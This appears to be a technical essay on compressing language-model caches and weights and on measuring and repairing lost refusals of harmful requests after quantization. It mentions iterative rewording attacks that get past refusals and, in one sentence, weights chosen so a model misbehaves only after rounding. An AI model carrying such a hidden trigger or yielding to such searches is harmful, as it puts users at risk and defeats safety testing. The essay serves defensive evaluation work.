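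A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its size and seven bits for its digits. Most numbers in a cache use one of a few exponents, so a coder can give those exponents short codes and still recover every bit. The Inference blog's *Speculative KV coding* (2026) estimates that a 16-bit cache holds about 11 bits of information per number, so plain coding saves about 30% of the memory. After decoding, attention uses exactly the original keys and values, so there is no distortion to limit.

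The main drawback is the time decompression takes. In *ZipFusion*, Chen, Wang and Xu (2026) measured three lossless coders that restore the cache before attention reads it, and decompression took 33% to 74% of the time spent generating text. Their own, simpler format divides the cache into blocks of 512 numbers. If all the exponents in a block lie within 16 consecutive values, the format stores each exponent in four bits instead of eight, which shrinks the block to 75% of its original size. It leaves other blocks unchanged. The attention code rebuilds the numbers as it uses them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same graphics memory then held 57 conversations instead of 46, and the server generated 26% more text per second.

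Much larger savings are possible in principle, because the prompt and the model's weights determine the cache. A server could recompute the whole cache instead of storing it, but that would be slow. The Inference blog describes using a second model that takes less compute to read the same prompt and predict each number in the cache, along with the likely size of its error. The coder then stores only the information needed to correct the predictions. This shrinks the cache by a factor of up to about four, but the second model has to run both when the server compresses the cache and when it restores it. The memory limit that Haris and Onak proved doesn't rule this out, because it concerns arbitrary keys and values.

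The fourfold saving applies to a cache already rounded to FP8, so the compression is exact only relative to that 8-bit cache. If FP8 rounding has already removed some of a model's refusals, as it did with Qwen-2.5-7B, a lossless coder will not restore them. Plain coding also saves less at low precision. The Inference blog reports that it saves only 5% to 7% on 4-bit weights, and that savings on low-precision caches are likely to be similar.

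### Letting the original model check a compressed draft

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, found a way to use a faster model without relying on it to match the original. The faster model drafts several tokens, and the original model computes its own probabilities for all those positions in one parallel pass. Let q be the draft model's distribution at a given position and p the original's. The program keeps a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it discards the rest of the draft and replaces x with a token y, chosen with probability proportional to max(0, p(y) − q(y)).

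Suppose the original model begins its reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help") 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. A badly compressed draft model begins with "I" 40% of the time and with "Sure" 60% of the time. The program always keeps "I". It keeps "Sure" one time in six, which is 10% of all cases. In the remaining 50% of cases, it replaces "Sure" with "I", the only word the draft model chose too rarely. The final replies begin with "I" 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, exactly as the original's do.

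The same arithmetic works for any two distributions. Token x survives from the draft with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and comes in as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

The guarantee therefore holds for every draft model, even one that never refuses. Under greedy decoding, the program keeps drafted tokens until one differs from the original model's top choice, then replaces that token with the original's choice.

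A worse draft model makes generation slower but doesn't change the output. The chance of keeping a drafted token is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, or 50% in the example. If the program keeps 80% of tokens and drafts five at a time, Leviathan and colleagues calculate that each pass of the original model yields 3.69 tokens on average and that generation takes 1.63 times the usual arithmetic, not counting the draft model's computation. Low distortion helps speed because the program keeps more tokens from a more accurate draft model.

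*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found no detectable change in the output distribution on consumer hardware, but only two of the tested configurations ran faster than ordinary decoding.

### Where the full cache goes

The original model still needs its full, uncompressed cache to check the draft model's output, so the method uses no less memory than running the original alone. In *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (2026), quantization shrinks the draft model's cache by 66% to 71%, but the original's cache stays the same size. If the draft model's cache made up a fifth of the two caches' combined size, a 70% reduction in it would shrink the total by only 14%.

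*VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by moving the full cache to the computer's ordinary memory. The graphics processor keeps only a compressed cache, which the model uses to draft, and briefly loads the full cache for each check. In one of the paper's examples, each conversation has a 4 GB cache and a 1 GB compressed copy. Storing both takes 5 GB, but the full cache is in cheaper memory most of the time.

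Checks can be rare because the draft comes from the same model with the same weights. With caches compressed to a quarter of their size, about 19 of 30 drafted tokens passed the check in a 32-billion-parameter model and about 23 of 30 in a 70-billion-parameter one. On long texts, the system generated text 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast as ordinary decoding with the full cache.

Without the checks, small differences add up. Yao and colleagues discarded three quarters of a cache and measured a KL divergence of about 0.023 per token. After 250 tokens the total was about 6, so the compressed model was roughly 400 times less likely than the original to produce a typical reply from the original.

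### A compressed checker and rounding errors

If the checking model is itself compressed, p in the formula is the compressed model's distribution, so the output follows that distribution instead of the original's. *QuantSpec* (Tiwari, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses a 4-bit cache for drafting and an 8-bit cache for checking. The two caches share bits, so the draft's cache takes no extra memory, and the check accepts more than 90% of drafted tokens. But if the 8-bit cache causes the model to answer a request the original would refuse, the check won't restore the refusal.

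Even a full-precision check preserves the output only up to floating-point rounding. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, say their guarantee holds "within hardware numerics". Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, tested a system whose guarantee is exact in theory. In bfloat16, only 45% of its replies to 1,190 prompts matched the ordinary output token for token.

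This sounds worse than it is, because one near tie can change every later token. *FACT* (2026) compares single positions after identical text. In 32-bit arithmetic, speculative and ordinary decoding agreed at all 52,224 positions. In bfloat16, they agreed at 12,672 of 12,800, and at every disagreement the top two logits differed by at most two of the smallest bfloat16 steps. By contrast, *SpecPilot* (2026) points out that a low-precision check can change tokens that were not close to a tie.

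### How many prompts does a test need?

Anyone who deploys a lossy copy without such checks has to rely on testing. The most direct test is to give the original and the copy the same harmful requests and count how often one refuses and the other complies.

Suppose a compressed copy still refuses every one of n independently chosen prompts that the original refuses. If the copy's true rate of lost refusals on such prompts were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on f of about 3/n. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%. A copy that refused every test prompt could therefore still lose about 5,700 refusals over a million similar requests.

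| Flips in the test | Prompts needed to show a rate below 1% | Prompts needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |

Only prompts that the original refuses count towards n. Mistral-7B refused 328 of the 520 AdvBench requests at full precision, so even if the compressed model had refused all 328, the upper limit on the rate of lost refusals would have been 0.9%.

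A looser standard is that the overall refusal rate stays the same, so flips in opposite directions cancel. To test this, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact one-sided McNemar test, which looks only at prompts where the two models disagree and checks whether the copy does worse on more of them than chance would explain. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) argues that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the models are equivalent, since a small enough test never finds one. It proposes setting a tolerable difference in advance and running two one-sided tests, which together must rule out a larger drop and a larger rise.

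Mistral's 4-bit cache shows how much the result can depend on the test. It lost 50 refusals and gained 44. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this unfavorable would occur about 30% of the time, so McNemar's test gives no evidence of harm. Compliance rose by 1.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.9 to +4.2, so the compressed model would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of five points but fail one with a tolerance of three. A tester would need at least 4,900 prompts to certify a tolerance of one point at this rate of disagreement. Even then, a pass would be compatible with 15% of the original refusals having flipped.

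Tests also need a baseline, such as Kaya's 8-bit copies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) uses a 4-bit model to draft text and the full-precision model to check it, which should leave the output distribution unchanged. If the judge finds a difference between two ordinary samples from the original, the judge or the analysis is biased. If it finds a difference only in the checked version, the software has a bug.

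### Certifying only the safer decisions

Xiao and Cao prove a limit that covers only some of a compressed system's decisions. The user fixes an acceptance rule on separate data, such as accepting a decision only if its compressed margin exceeds a cutoff. Fresh data, divided into n independent blocks, then give a limit on how often the accepted decisions are wrong. In their vector searches, a block is one query with all its candidates, and decisions within a block may depend on one another in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of accepted decisions that flip is at most

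(F + √(ln(S/δ)/(2n))) / C

Here C is the average share of decisions the rule accepts, F is the average share that are both accepted and flipped, and S is the number of rules considered. The limit requires no assumptions about the distribution of errors or margins.

This formula needs a very large number of blocks to bound rare failures. With one rule, 1,024 blocks and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 3.8%, so the limit can't fall below that even if nothing flips. In the experiments, 1,024 blocks gave average limits of 6.75% for ranking decisions and 7.99% for pruning decisions, and all the flip rates on new blocks were lower. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million blocks, while the count of clean results needs 30,000 prompts. Xiao and Cao also offer a version that adapts to the observed variance, which should do better when flips are rare.

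The idea could also apply to chat models. A block could be a conversation, and a server could pass requests with a small refusal margin to the full-precision model. But a large margin doesn't always prevent a decision from flipping. When Xiao and Cao kept only the 20% of decisions whose exact margins were largest relative to the noise, pruning flips fell from 3.84% to 0.12%, but ranking flips fell only from 8.58% to 5.27%.

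### Users don't draw prompts at random

All these limits apply only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts, and a different system prompt is enough to break that assumption. With an instruction to refuse harmful requests, Mistral kept nearly all the refusals it lost without one, so a limit measured with the instruction would be little evidence of how the model behaves without it.

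If each rewording of a harmful request has a 0.1% chance of getting past a refusal, a test of 520 rewordings will most likely find no failures, but someone who tries 1,000 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of succeeding. People who learn from each refusal, by keeping the wordings that came closest and varying them, will usually need fewer tries, because their search moves towards the decision boundary, where small errors matter most. Testing more random prompts doesn't reproduce this search, so a tester would have to let attackers search against both the original and the copy, with the same effort, and compare how often they succeed.

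In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behavior, then extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities, which grows predictably with the number of queries. Comparing such forecasts for the original model and its compressed copy could reveal a difference that a short test missed. The test queries still have to resemble what users will send.

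Someone can also deliberately choose a model's weights so that it behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after rounding, and no limit on the size of the rounding error rules this out.

### Repairs aimed at refusals

*Q-resafe* tries to undo the damage rather than measure it, by retraining the quantized model to prefer the original model's replies to its own. It gives both models the same prompts, labels the original's reply as the better one, and adjusts the quantized weights with a standard method for learning from such pairs. To limit side effects, it ranks the weights by the product of their size and their gradient and updates only the top 60%. It stores the updated weights in the same low-bit format, so the model doesn't get larger.

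For Llama-2-7B-Chat at four bits, this repair cut the success rate of harmful requests from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours on one graphics processor. The original's rate was 0.3%, so the repaired copy still complied about six times as often. Updating only the top 20% of weights left the rate at 13.9%. At two bits, the rate after repair was 12.4%. The study covers two models with seven billion parameters and rounds only their weights, so it provides no evidence about a compressed cache. Its main results also don't compare the copy with the original prompt by prompt.

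*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* avoids retraining. It scores each weight by its squared gradient on safety and fairness examples, minus its squared gradient on ordinary text. It keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to four with AWQ. These are the shares of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B to harmful prompts in three languages:

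| Language | Original | Plain 4-bit AWQ | With protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

The protected copy is much safer than the original, which is welcome, but it doesn't preserve the original's behavior. In Korean it is 51 points from the original, while the plain 4-bit copy is only 6 points away. It is odd that restoring most of the original weights moves the model so far from its original behavior, and a user who wanted the same model would have to find out what else had changed.

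The memory use is also hard to justify. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at four takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight. DFloat11, which Chen, Wang and Xu cite, compresses weights losslessly to about the same size (70% of 16 bits). Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. On Llama, that version complied with fewer harmful requests than the original on two tests, but its accuracy on SafetyBench was 2.7 points lower.

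The cache repairs that Xu and colleagues chose with their per-channel diagnostic mostly cost far less memory, though they too left some refusals lost.

### What the assurance costs

Qwen3 8B needs 4.5 GiB of cache for a text of 32,768 tokens. The sizes below are calculated from the bit-widths alone and leave out the small overhead of scales and other bookkeeping.

| Method | Compressed cache | Further cost | What stays the same |
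|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lossless coding | 3.1 GiB | Decoding time | The original's output |
| 4-bit draft with a full-precision check | 1.1 GiB | 4.5 GiB elsewhere, extra arithmetic | The original's output |
| FP8 cache with a predictor model | 0.6 GiB at best | Two runs of the predictor | The FP8 model's output |
| 4-bit cache with a flip test | 1.1 GiB | Testing each new copy | Most decisions on similar prompts |

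On a server with plenty of ordinary memory, checking a compressed model's draft against the original preserves the original's refusals and keeps most of the saving in graphics memory. On a phone, the processors usually share one memory, so this approach saves no memory, and a lossy copy may be the only one that fits.

Testing such a compressed copy takes little computing. If both models write 200 tokens for each of 30,000 prompts, they generate 12 million tokens in total, and the test only has to be run once. Finding enough independent prompts is harder. Xu and colleagues had fewer than 2,000 prompts, many of them harmless, and rewording the same few hundred harmful requests doesn't produce 30,000 independent ones.
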